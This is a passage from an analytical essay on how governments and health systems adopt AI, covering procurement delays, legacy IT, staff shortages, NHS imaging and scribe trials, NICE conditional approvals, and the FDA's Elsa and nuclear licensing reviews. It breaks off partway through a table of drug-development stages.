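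Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, some of Anthropic's products are going through FedRAMP 20x for use elsewhere in government.

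Military staff who had built their work around Claude had at most six months to replace it, for reasons unrelated to how well it did that work. The Pentagon's own worry was also about dependence, since a supplier can change a model or restrict its use after the customer has come to rely on it. An agency could protect itself against both risks by testing a second company's model on the same work and getting security approval for it in advance. Paying for two sets of tests and approvals is hard to justify for drafting emails but probably worthwhile for a system that determines whether people receive their benefits on time.

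## How do skills, old systems and rules limit what public bodies can absorb?

An agency that has bought an AI assistant and approved its security still needs someone who knows where in its work to use it. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes helping California's unemployment agency in the summer of 2020. A handful of its 5,000 employees understood individual parts of its computer systems, and nobody understood how the parts worked together. Many more understood the procurement documents for a new system, which the agency had been trying to buy for eleven years.

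Officials with little AI expertise tend to ask their suppliers what they might use AI for, and end up discussing a new contract even though the agency may need to hire someone instead. An agency with little expertise does not see why it would want more, which is close to what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout.

### Skills

American agencies seldom advertise for AI skills. They have listed more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of those listings mentioned AI, according to Brookings. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024. President Biden ordered a hiring surge in October 2023, and AI listings reached 318 in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. The government expected the surge to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year.

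Much of that second wave probably never arrived. The Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025, and between January of that year and the Brookings report in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That count is a rough guide, since some advertisements for AI work never mention AI. Recent recruits were also the easiest to dismiss, because probation can last up to three years, but nobody seems to know how many of the surge's recruits left.

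Britain struggles to fill digital jobs in government. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, found that about half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. For technical architects, who design how an organisation's systems fit together, the pay gap with the private sector was 35%, or about £30,000 a year. Mian (2026), the senior official at the technology department, told the committee in July that a coordinated programme of workforce reform and training would deal with the problem, but part of that programme was still to come.

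These figures may exaggerate the shortage for simple uses of AI. Pahlka points out that governments mostly need people who can use existing models, a much more common skill than building them. The best person for this is often a caseworker who knows the job well and is curious enough to experiment.

An agency needs specialists more when it wants to rely on an AI tool. Someone has to collect several hundred old cases with known answers, run the tool on them and decide which errors are tolerable. An engineer can set up the test, but only an experienced caseworker can judge whether the answers are right. Without both, the tool may never get beyond a pilot.

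### Records that software cannot reach

The Public Accounts Committee also reported an official estimate that 28% of central government's computer systems were legacy systems in 2024. The estimate includes systems that are too expensive or too risky to keep. One legacy system, the Police National Computer, dates from 1974 and was still in use as the main database of criminal records in 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023).

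The committee says this matters because AI needs good data to learn. That applies less to general-purpose models, which come already trained, but they still need the records for each case they are used on.

An AI assistant for benefits caseworkers may need to check whether a claimant's income has changed. A modern database lets other software request the record, but an old one may have only screens for a person to type into, or may release its data once a night in a large file. Without a connection, the caseworker has to copy the record across by hand, which uses up some of the time the assistant saves. Engineers can build a connection, but first they have to find out what each field in the old database means, and the people who knew may have retired.

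Errors also accumulate when a tool combines records. If an assistant uses one fact from each of five databases, and each database is right 95% of the time, all five facts will be right in only about 77% of cases, assuming the errors are unrelated. An experienced caseworker may know which database is always out of date, but the assistant can't allow for this unless somebody supplies that information.

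In a National Audit Office survey, 62% of 87 government bodies called access to good data a barrier to AI. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reviewed 43 studies, consulted 21 experts and listed 13 kinds of data problem, including poor quality and weak governance. This is a useful checklist, but it does not show how much delay each problem causes. The studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are much better at reading scanned forms and untidy notes.

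### The British position in 2026

Nobody has properly updated the 28% estimate. In May 2026 the think tank Re:State blamed old systems on decades of underinvestment and fragmented strategy, according to Horton's (2026) *Public sector reform ‘will stall’ without legacy IT overhaul*. It found that nearly a quarter of 319 central government systems had the highest risk rating, according to TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*. This does not show that the problem has shrunk from 28%, because the 319 are only the systems that officials had assessed for legacy risk, and the ratings date from January 2025. About 15% of public bodies cannot accurately describe their own old technology, City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reports.

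Parliament and the technology department disagree about what to do with such poor information. In April 2026 the Public Accounts Committee argued that the department already knew enough to choose priorities, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. The department replied in May that its 2024 data left out the NHS, the police and local councils, and nobody had updated them since. It added that the risk scores do not reliably show where staff lose most time to workarounds, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

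The department is right about the scores, because a system's security does not determine how easily it can be connected to an AI tool. But the department does not need a full inventory to begin. It could ask departments which old systems are delaying their current AI projects and fix those first.

Money is another obstacle. The government had promised repair plans for its 72 riskiest systems, but 21 had no repair funding in early 2025. The government's *State of digital government review* found that budgets favour new programmes over upkeep. Departments had also spent repair money on other things, and the Treasury has since begun to monitor this, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

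### How rules harden on the way down

Pahlka mainly argues that a flexible law becomes rigid as it passes down through an organisation, which she calls the "cascade of rigidity". Her clearest example is FISMA, the American law on the security of government computer systems. Technical teams are supposed to choose the security measures that suit their project from a menu of about 300. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all of them, which can add months or years and leaves less time for testing.

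This happens because managers at several levels have to approve the launch, and most of them cannot judge which security measures matter. Compliance officers can, however, see that a team has skipped some. If hackers later break in, skipping those measures will look like negligence even if they were irrelevant. Everyone has to accept the risk, so one objection can stop the launch.

Suppose each manager independently approves 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. If two managers have to sign, 64% of good plans and 16% of bad ones get through. If six have to sign, almost no bad plans get through, but only about a quarter of good ones do.

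The same thing happens in hiring. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and then applied for a job there. His application listed programming tools by name, and a personnel officer rejected it because he or she could not match them to the job description. The law, which says agencies must hire on merit, did not require this, but over the years agencies had come to believe that only personnel staff could safely assess applicants.

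Pahlka expected Biden's 2023 order on AI to become rigid in the same way. The order called for public consultation, studies of how a tool affects different groups, and ways to appeal or opt out. Taken literally, these rules might have let people opt out of the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s.

Pahlka's prediction never got a full test, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though his budget office kept many of its structures. The evidence since then is mixed. Agencies' reported uses of AI kept growing fast, and many agencies put high-impact tools into operation with incomplete safeguards paperwork. She explains convincingly how rules become rigid, but her evidence is a set of cases, which can't show how often this happens.

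### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose an AI assistant would shorten the wait for 100,000 claimants by a week, with a 5% chance of an embarrassing failure. The claimants would get almost all the benefit. The official who approves it may get some thanks, but could be blamed for a failure because they signed the approval. If the official refuses, the claimants will wait as long as before and are unlikely to blame anyone.

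Promotion can make this caution spread. Harrington (1999), in *Rigidity of Social Systems*, modelled a hierarchy in which people copy those who have been promoted. In the model, rigid behaviour became more common than flexible behaviour, and a more volatile environment sometimes made people more resistant to change. The work is theoretical and uses no data from real ministries, but it is a reason to doubt that faster progress in AI will by itself make an office more adaptable.

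Federal technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot told Brookings that explicit permission from a supervisor to experiment had been important. Orders from the White House also made it safer for them to do so. But the Trump administration tied AI to job cuts, which gives an employee who discovers that AI can do half of their job a good reason to keep quiet about it.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the British government for promoting a supposed £45 billion annual saving from digitisation. The committee warned that civil servants learn from such claims that optimism is rewarded more than honest results. Politicians' incentives may also help explain why pilots are so common, since a minister can announce one without having to rely on the tool.

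### What the rules protect

Many of these rules exist because officials once had too much freedom. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, American politicians handed out government jobs to their supporters. Rules also help ensure that claimants in the same circumstances get the same answer, and that anyone refused can find out why and appeal. With an ordinary database, an official can trace a strange result step by step. Brookings notes that tracing a result is harder when an AI system recommends refusing a benefit, and automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia have already caused serious hardship.

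*How AI destroys institutions* (2026) argues more broadly that a clear hierarchy with fixed roles and rules lets an institution change while people continue to accept its decisions. It also claims that AI is likely to destroy civic institutions. That seems too strong for an AI assistant that drafts letters for a named official to check, but it is much more convincing if nobody can say who made a decision.

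Good protections can obstruct one another. In 2021 Biden ordered agencies to examine whether their programmes treated groups fairly. A study of 25 agencies' plans found that 21 reported serious problems getting the data. Pahlka writes that this was largely because of laws that protect privacy and limit government forms.

An agency can sometimes drop a cautious habit without losing the protection it provides. The US Digital Service and the government's personnel office tried letting specialists assess job applicants in their own field, under the same merit rules. The new hires were better, according to Pahlka, and managers were more satisfied. But more discretion could let favouritism back in, so agencies that allow it should record the reasons for each choice.

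### Training and in-house teams

The strongest claim for training comes from *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the Brazilian study that reported faster case processing in a health department's control office. The study also covers an office in an economic development department. Staff in both offices took a 20-hour course on how AI works, how to write instructions for it and how to protect personal data. They used free versions of commercial tools, and a person reviewed every document before it went out.

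In the second office, the average processing time fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, even though the number of cases rose from 256 to 336. This result is more convincing than the health department's, because the health department had fewer cases after the training.

The study still can't show that training caused the improvement, because it compares each office only with its own past. Vinicius Gomes, who wrote it, also designed and taught the course and managed both offices. Gomes arrived as a new manager shortly before the gains began, and the offices reorganised their work at the same time, as the study acknowledges. Any of these changes could have cut the delay. Training several similar offices in random order would be a much better test.

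Its title also overstates the evidence. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, considers excessive risk management, rigid hierarchies and divisions between departments the main barrier. Neither source compares the barriers directly, and the main barrier may differ between offices.

There is less evidence on in-house teams. Pahlka compares two American projects from around 2024. The tax authority built an online filing tool, Direct File, with its own developers and others from across government, and 90% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The education department relied on traditional contracts for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of parents' income. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Direct File was a small pilot while the aid form had to work for students across the country. As far as Pahlka knows, neither project used AI.

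In-house teams have a clear advantage with AI because they can change a tool as soon as staff find a problem, without negotiating with a contractor. But these teams are easy to lose. In 2025, the Trump administration closed 18F, which built software for other agencies.

### Can AI fix the shortages that hold it back?

Old software is the most promising case. Britain's technology department tested AI tools for repairing old code with the environment department, Defra, and reported that the tools completed nine months' work in four weeks. The nine months must be an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them. After the test, Defra's staff carried on without outside help, and the tests expanded to four more organisations. The published summary does not show whether the four weeks included testing the new code and moving live records to it, which can take longer than rewriting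 the code.

Defra's projects to deal with ageing technology cost £312 million between 2022 and 2025, according to *Defra strategy DG sets out priorities on tackling ageing IT* (Trendall, 2025).

Replacing old code will not simplify a complicated benefit, though. Many American unemployment systems run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, but Pahlka argues in a podcast quoted by StationLM that the real difficulty is the number of rules the systems have to follow. AI can translate the code and could probably also find rules that overlap or contradict each other, but only legislators and officials can repeal them.

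AI can also relieve some of the skills shortage. In the Brazilian health department, many staff who drafted legal decisions had trained in health, and an AI assistant loaded with the relevant laws helped them with the legal reasoning. But a supervisor still had to recognise a bad draft, so the office needed some expertise of its own.

AI can match records across databases and find those that give different addresses for the same claimant. It may not be able to tell which address is right unless someone asks the claimant, and it cannot give a department legal permission to share the data.

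Defra's experience suggests a way around lockout. A central team lent it enough expertise to get started, and its own staff learned by doing the work. This approach costs money before it saves any. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a private discussion among American officials and experts argued for this kind of early spending on people and well-organised data.

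Using AI to comply with cautious rules could easily backfire. A model could draft the paperwork for all 300 FISMA measures in an afternoon, but every manager in the chain would have more to read before signing. The unnecessary measures would also seem to take little effort, so there would be less pressure to drop them. The law already lets the technical team choose only the measures its project needs.

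## Can health systems turn working AI tools into better care?

Scarce skills, incompatible computers and slow sign-offs delayed an NHS programme in England that began in July 2023. The programme provided £21 million for AI tools that look for lung cancer and other problems on chest scans. The money went to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups of hospital trusts that share radiology work. These networks included 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, which run its general hospitals, so the funding averaged about £320,000 per trust.

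Suppliers had to meet the rules on medical devices, data protection and computer security before they could bid. So the hospitals started with funding and a list of vetted suppliers, which is more than most public bodies have when they consider an AI tool.

Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied 10 of the 12 networks between March and September 2024. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. The programme ran well behind its plan:

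| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use on patients | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

The plan allowed about a month between signing a contract and using the tool. The three closely studied networks took two to nine months, and their contracts were already late.

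### Where the time went

Each network ran its own competition and received between four and nine bids. Some members of the selection panels doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers also sent so much technical paperwork that panels could easily miss something important. A demonstration on each network's own computers might have helped more, since few bids accounted for local systems.

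Sixteen suppliers bid, but all nine networks that had made a choice picked one of the same two. A single national competition might have reached a similar result with far less work. Instead, every network had to handle queries from losing suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with this before.

The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their members, so some asked one trust to sign for the rest, while in others every trust did its own contracting. This added several weeks.

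Then engineers had to connect the software to each trust's image archive and radiology records. Trusts had bought different systems, so the engineers often had to repeat the work at each one. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common archive. The move delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install, so some of the delay was an investment, as in the J-curve.

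Trusts also had their own forms for data protection and patient safety, and many would not or could not accept another trust's version. Some committees that had to approve the forms rarely met. In one trust, the safety officer joined a longer project meeting to go through the risks, and approval came sooner. Other trusts could do the same without buying anything.

Networks with a dedicated project manager found it much easier to keep the programme moving. In other networks, clinicians did this work on top of their normal jobs during a busy winter. The programme was meant to relieve overstretched radiology departments, but it first needed a lot of their time.

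The study is good evidence of what caused the delays, but it can't show how many weeks each cause added. It may also understate the difficulties. One of the two missing networks was having so much trouble with the programme that it had no capacity to take part in the research. Most interviewees were closely involved in the programme, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed more negative views.

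### Why faster software may not mean faster reading

The fund aimed to speed up diagnosis and ease pressure on staff. But the networks' rules required people to assess each scan themselves before they looked at the AI's result, and the human judgement took precedence. This protects patients from a radiologist who trusts the software too much, but the AI can't save any time on the first reading, and checking its result adds a little time.

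The tools could still catch something that the radiologist had missed, and they could move urgent scans up the queue, which eight of the ten networks intended to do. Suppose a department receives and reads 50 chest X-rays a day and has a backlog of 500, so each patient waits ten days. If AI moves the five most worrying scans to the front each day, those patients get a result the same day and the other 45 wait about eleven days. The average wait is still ten days. This is worthwhile if the five include most of the cancers, but it doesn't ease the shortage of radiologists.

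Better care also depends on what happens after an X-ray is read. One network introduced standard codes for X-ray reports. The code for a strong suspicion of cancer called for a CT scan, which is more detailed, within 72 hours. A hospital could adopt such a code with or without AI.

A second phase of the research was meant to find out whether the tools improved care and what they cost. In *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) planned to study three trusts in depth and up to nine others in less detail, and to compare results with hospitals that did not use the tools. They expected data problems because hospitals did not consistently link chest-scan records to later tests, treatment and survival. They also could not follow patients for years because the study would last only about one year. They therefore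 planned to fill some of the gaps with mathematical models.

This limits how much the second phase can prove. It can measure whether patients got their results sooner, but any estimate of lives saved will depend heavily on the models' assumptions. Even the simpler figures were hard to get. Seven of the ten networks struggled to quickly produce data on their hospitals' performance before AI, although the programme released money only after hospitals had supplied it.

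### AI that writes the notes

AI note-taking has spread much faster than the English chest-scan fund's tools, which took sixteen months to reach 24 trusts. The software, often called an ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, made such a tool widely available in 2023. Within ten weeks, 3,442 of its doctors had used it in about 303,000 consultations, according to Tierney and colleagues (2024) in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation*.

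The difference is partly because Permanente is a single organisation. But a note-taking tool is also much easier for an organisation to adopt. A doctor can start or stop using it on a phone without changing a colleague's work, and doctors already had to check and sign their own notes. Doctors also benefit from the tool themselves, whereas the IT staff who connect a chest-scan tool do the work for patients they don't treat.

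The time saved is smaller than this enthusiasm suggests. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health in California to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors using Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors using either scribe reported some improvement in stress and workload, but occasionally found clinically significant mistakes in the drafts.

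A doctor who writes 20 notes a day at five minutes each would save about ten minutes with Nabla. The doctors used it in only about 30% of their consultations. If all the saving came from those consultations, Nabla cut writing time in them by roughly a third, so doctors who used it more often could save much more. But the doctors may have chosen the consultations where it helped most, in which case using it in all of them would add less.

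In a trial of 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, an AI scribe reduced exhaustion and detachment from work but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment (Afshar and colleagues, 2025). Patients also benefit if their doctors pay them more attention or stay in the job longer, but neither trial was designed to show whether patients' health improved.

The NHS has started to buy AI scribes for whole regions. Robinson (2026), in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*, reported that NHS England's Midlands region had chosen Heidi Healthcare as its only supplier. Choosing one supplier for the region avoids the repeated competitions of the chest-scan programme but leaves hospitals dependent on one company. That dependence is less risky than with most medical software because doctors can go back to typing their notes.

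### What changed in breast screening

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI saved much more reading work because only scans with the highest of ten risk scores went to two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, although the two groups were almost the same size.

In MASAI's later results, 82 cancers appeared between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial is therefore good evidence that women were no worse off with fewer readings, but not that AI prevented these cancers.

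Like MASAI, a larger study in Germany found that radiologists detected more cancers at screening when they used AI. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, according to *The Deployment Gap*. They recalled about the same proportion of women for further tests in both groups. The software showed a warning if a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a scan that it had flagged, and these warnings led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Radiologists also spent 43% less time on scans that the software marked as normal. But they could choose when to use the AI, so the two groups of scans may have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

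Some screening programmes adopted AI without waiting for MASAI to finish. In November 2021, Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began having only one radiologist read the scans that its software rated low-risk. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen et al., 2024) compared about 60,000 women screened before the change with a similar number screened afterwards. Radiologists' reading workload fell by a third, cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it shows that a public screening service can change its reading rule in routine care.

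Few countries use AI nationwide for any kind of medical imaging. All the health systems interviewed by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, use some AI, but only 10% of imaging applications operate at national scale. England's trial of AI in breast screening is still recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*.

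Even complete success would free few radiologists. England screens about two million women a year, with two readings each, for a total of four million readings. If a reading takes one minute, cutting the number by 44% would save about 29,000 hours a year, or the working time of roughly 18 people. The national shortage is well over a thousand radiologists, which supports the Royal College of Radiologists' view that AI is no quick fix. The larger benefit may come from finding cancers earlier, if later results confirm that this helps women live longer.

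### How much evidence is enough?

In July 2026, the NHS announced what it called "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence tools" as part of a £10 billion technology programme (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). One tool in the NHS App will direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. It should reach 200,000 people in its first year, but health leaders have questioned the evidence behind it (Stan, 2026, *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*).

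A radiologist checks what a scan-reading tool finds, but an app may advise patients before any clinician has heard about their symptoms. If the app had 200,000 users in its first year and wrongly reassured one in 100, that would be 2,000 people. If it were too cautious and sent an extra 5% to a GP, it would create 10,000 more appointments. A test on written case histories can estimate how often the app would wrongly reassure people, but only real use will show how patients respond to its advice.

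The first year could provide much of the missing evidence. Because 200,000 people are less than half a percent of England's population, the NHS could offer the tool in some randomly chosen areas before others. It could then compare areas with and without the tool on emergency visits, GP appointments and how often patients with serious illnesses sought help too late.

For AI tools that help detect prostate cancer, the NHS is trying a compromise between waiting for proof and buying without it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, runs "early-use assessments" of products that have regulatory approval but need more evidence. NICE can recommend these products on the condition that researchers collect the evidence while hospitals use them, as its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect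 prostate cancer on MRI* explains.

On 23 October 2026, NICE published draft guidance backing five AI tools that mark suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. Hospitals could use them with NHS funding for two years while researchers gather evidence, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*. NICE wanted more research on two others, hProstate and mdProstate, before hospitals use them in this way. A radiologist would still review every scan. NICE's committee thought the tools showed the most promise for hospitals without specialist readers, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

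Accuracy will not be enough, because NICE also wants to know how the tools affect the number of biopsies, the wait for a diagnosis, radiologists' workload and patients' outcomes. Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, warned against treating a tool's ability to find suspicious areas as proof of better outcomes. Many prostate tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them can lead to needless biopsies and treatment.

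If 1,000 men have a scan and 300 of them have a cancer that needs treatment, a tool that detects another 5% of those cancers finds 15 more. If it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 700 men, 35 of them may have an unnecessary biopsy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 15 cancers are and how many of them doctors would soon have found anyway, neither of which an accuracy score measures.

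Two years is long enough to count biopsies and measure waiting times, but too short to show whether fewer men die of a slow-growing cancer. In an earlier decision, NICE gave four years to bowel-cancer tools that help doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. The prostate study will also need hospitals to connect scan results to biopsies and later treatment, a kind of link that was often missing in the chest-scan programme. Unless NICE addresses this at the start, by 2028 it could have five widely used tools and little more evidence than it has now.

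The assessment has also taken a while. NICE selected the topic in October 2025 and published the draft a year later, ten weeks after the planned date of 11 August 2026. But conditional approval lets hospitals start using a tool years earlier than if NICE waited for full proof. That seems a reasonable trade-off when a radiologist checks the tool's work, provided that NICE is willing to withdraw its support if the tool performs poorly.

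Up to 15 hospitals were already due to trial Pi, one of the five tools. The aim was to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month sooner, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025). Reading a scan doesn't take a month, so most of that reduction would have to come from shorter gaps between appointments. The new rapid route from scan to diagnosis, planned for Leeds as part of the project, may therefore matter more than the software. To find out, the NHS would need to compare Leeds with a hospital that made the same changes without AI.

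### Would a more centralised system do better?

The Health Foundation's *Lessons from the world's leading AI-enabled health systems* (2026) examines health systems in other countries for ideas the NHS could use. It draws on an event with Singapore's health ministry, Samsung Medical Centre in South Korea and the Mayo Clinic in the United States, according to a summary by TRFT Library and Knowledge Service. Singapore is the most useful comparison for the NHS because the government owns most hospitals there.

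Singapore's public hospitals and clinics belong to three main groups. One of them, the National University Health System, built its own AI platform, according to IHF's *Operational transformation using artificial intelligence*. A group that runs its own platform can add a new tool without setting up a separate system for it. A tool can reach nearly every public hospital in Singapore if the three groups approve and connect it, whereas in England each of the 124 acute trusts may have to do that work itself.

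Singapore's small size explains some of this advantage. It has about six million people, roughly as many as a large English region, so it is fairer to compare it with one English imaging network. The network that had already standardised its computers gained a similar benefit without changing who owned its hospitals. Singapore's good health and low costs are also poor evidence that AI has helped, because the country had both long before these tools existed.

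Singapore's government is now adapting general AI models to local patients. The project, SIMFONI, began in 2025 with diabetes, high blood pressure and related conditions, as well as eye diseases. Its leaders argue that most medical models were trained on data from Western patients and are less accurate in Singapore. They plan to eventually build the new models into the national records system, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026).

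Putting AI into the records that doctors already use would remove one of the main obstacles in the English chest-scan programme. The case for adapting the models is less certain, because by the time a local model is ready for the clinic, a newer general model may be better even on Singaporean patients. Singapore could check this by testing each new model on a reserved set of local cases. That would cost much less than training its own model and would be useful whichever performed better.

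## Can regulators keep up with AI and with what it produces?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medicines and many medical devices in America. In June 2025 it gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. They use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, check plans for clinical trials and choose which sites to inspect first, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026).

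Staff using early versions of Elsa had to find and upload each document. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a platform that combines data from more than 40 separate systems, and began connecting the two. A reviewer assessing a new implant should then be able to search earlier applications, trial results and injury reports together. Agencies with old, disconnected databases can't offer this search, however good their chatbot is, so HALO may prove more useful than Elsa's other new features. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, also thinks HALO and its link to Elsa may be the more important change for companies seeking approval.

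### Errors and time saved

Soon after the FDA launched its AI tool, Elsa, some staff called it accurate and helpful, while others said it gave them wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025). In July 2025, six current and former officials told CNN that Elsa cited nonexistent studies. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025).

These complaints are a poor guide to how often Elsa makes mistakes now, because the FDA switched its underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini in March 2026. The complaints also didn't include an error rate, so they can't be used to tell whether the switch helped.

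The FDA says tasks that used to take reviewers two to three days now take six minutes, according to Fox Rothschild's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*. Despite the title, these tasks are only part of a review, and companies still have to wait for slower steps such as factory inspections. The FDA also works to deadlines, so a reviewer who finishes early may start on another submission.

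There is no good public evidence yet that Elsa has shortened reviews. The FDA's announcement of Elsa 4.0 gives no review times, and Athni describes faster decisions only as a possibility. A comparison group is also hard to find because the whole agency got Elsa at about the same time.

The need for human checking may limit the gains. The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and outputs, but the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and rehired only some of them. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Fewer people may therefore be available to notice an invented study, even though Elsa can draft more summaries than before.

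Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the people who pushed for Elsa have also left, including Marty Makary, the former FDA commissioner, and the chief AI officer. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority.

In Britain, NICE worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, on *Care and consideration* (2026). The study examines what NICE would need to adopt, evaluate and govern internal AI tools ethically. It points out that many possible uses of AI in the public sector have little regulation or guidance, so a body like NICE has to work out many of its own rules.

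The study was probably too short to measure results. NICE planned a two-month contract, apparently for this work, starting at the end of January 2026. That is enough time to interview staff and examine a few tools, but NICE took a year to produce its draft guidance on prostate scans. To find out whether AI speeds up such guidance, researchers would have to follow several assessments from start to finish.

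### Nuclear licences

Applicants for American nuclear licences may soon draft applications much faster than the regulator can review them. The US Department of Energy tested an AI tool that drafted a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, which would typically take a team four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert judged the result about as good as a normal first draft.

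The tool did not always distinguish a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating range, which could make a dangerous condition look routine. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely. A ban seems excessive if experts correct an AI-written first draft, but the argument for one is much stronger if applicants skip that step and leave the regulator to find the errors.

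The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews these applications, has been more cautious. Its chatbot, SimplifAI, launched in August 2025 and uses the agency's own documents to answer questions. Most of its other AI uses were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Three months later, the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said AI was already shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

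Reviews have become faster, but AI can't explain most of the improvement. The NRC finished its safety review of a new type of reactor from TerraPower in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. It finished in December 2025, so about 14 of those months had passed before SimplifAI existed. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits ordinary changes, such as reviewing different parts of an application at the same time, with cutting schedules by up to eight months.

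The NRC is also losing the people who would check AI's work. One of its commissioners told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees and hired 59 in 16 months, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. Losses then slowed, with 68 departures and 55 hires between April and June, according to NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Those 55 hires may include the roughly 50 student interns the agency took on that spring.

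### How much of a drug's timeline is review?

Suppose a regulator became much faster, with or without AI. For a new drug, the gain would be smaller than many people expect. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations in 2010, in *How to improve R&D productivity*:

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a biological target and develop a molecule that acts on it | 4.5 years |
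| Preclinical tests | They test the molecule in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year |
| Phase I trials | A small number of people take the drug, mainly to check its safety | 1.5 years |
| Phase II trials | More patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | 2.5 years |
| Phase III trials | Large trials measure its benefits and side effects | 2.5 years |
| Review and launch | Regulators assess the evidence and the company brings the drug to market | 1.5 years |

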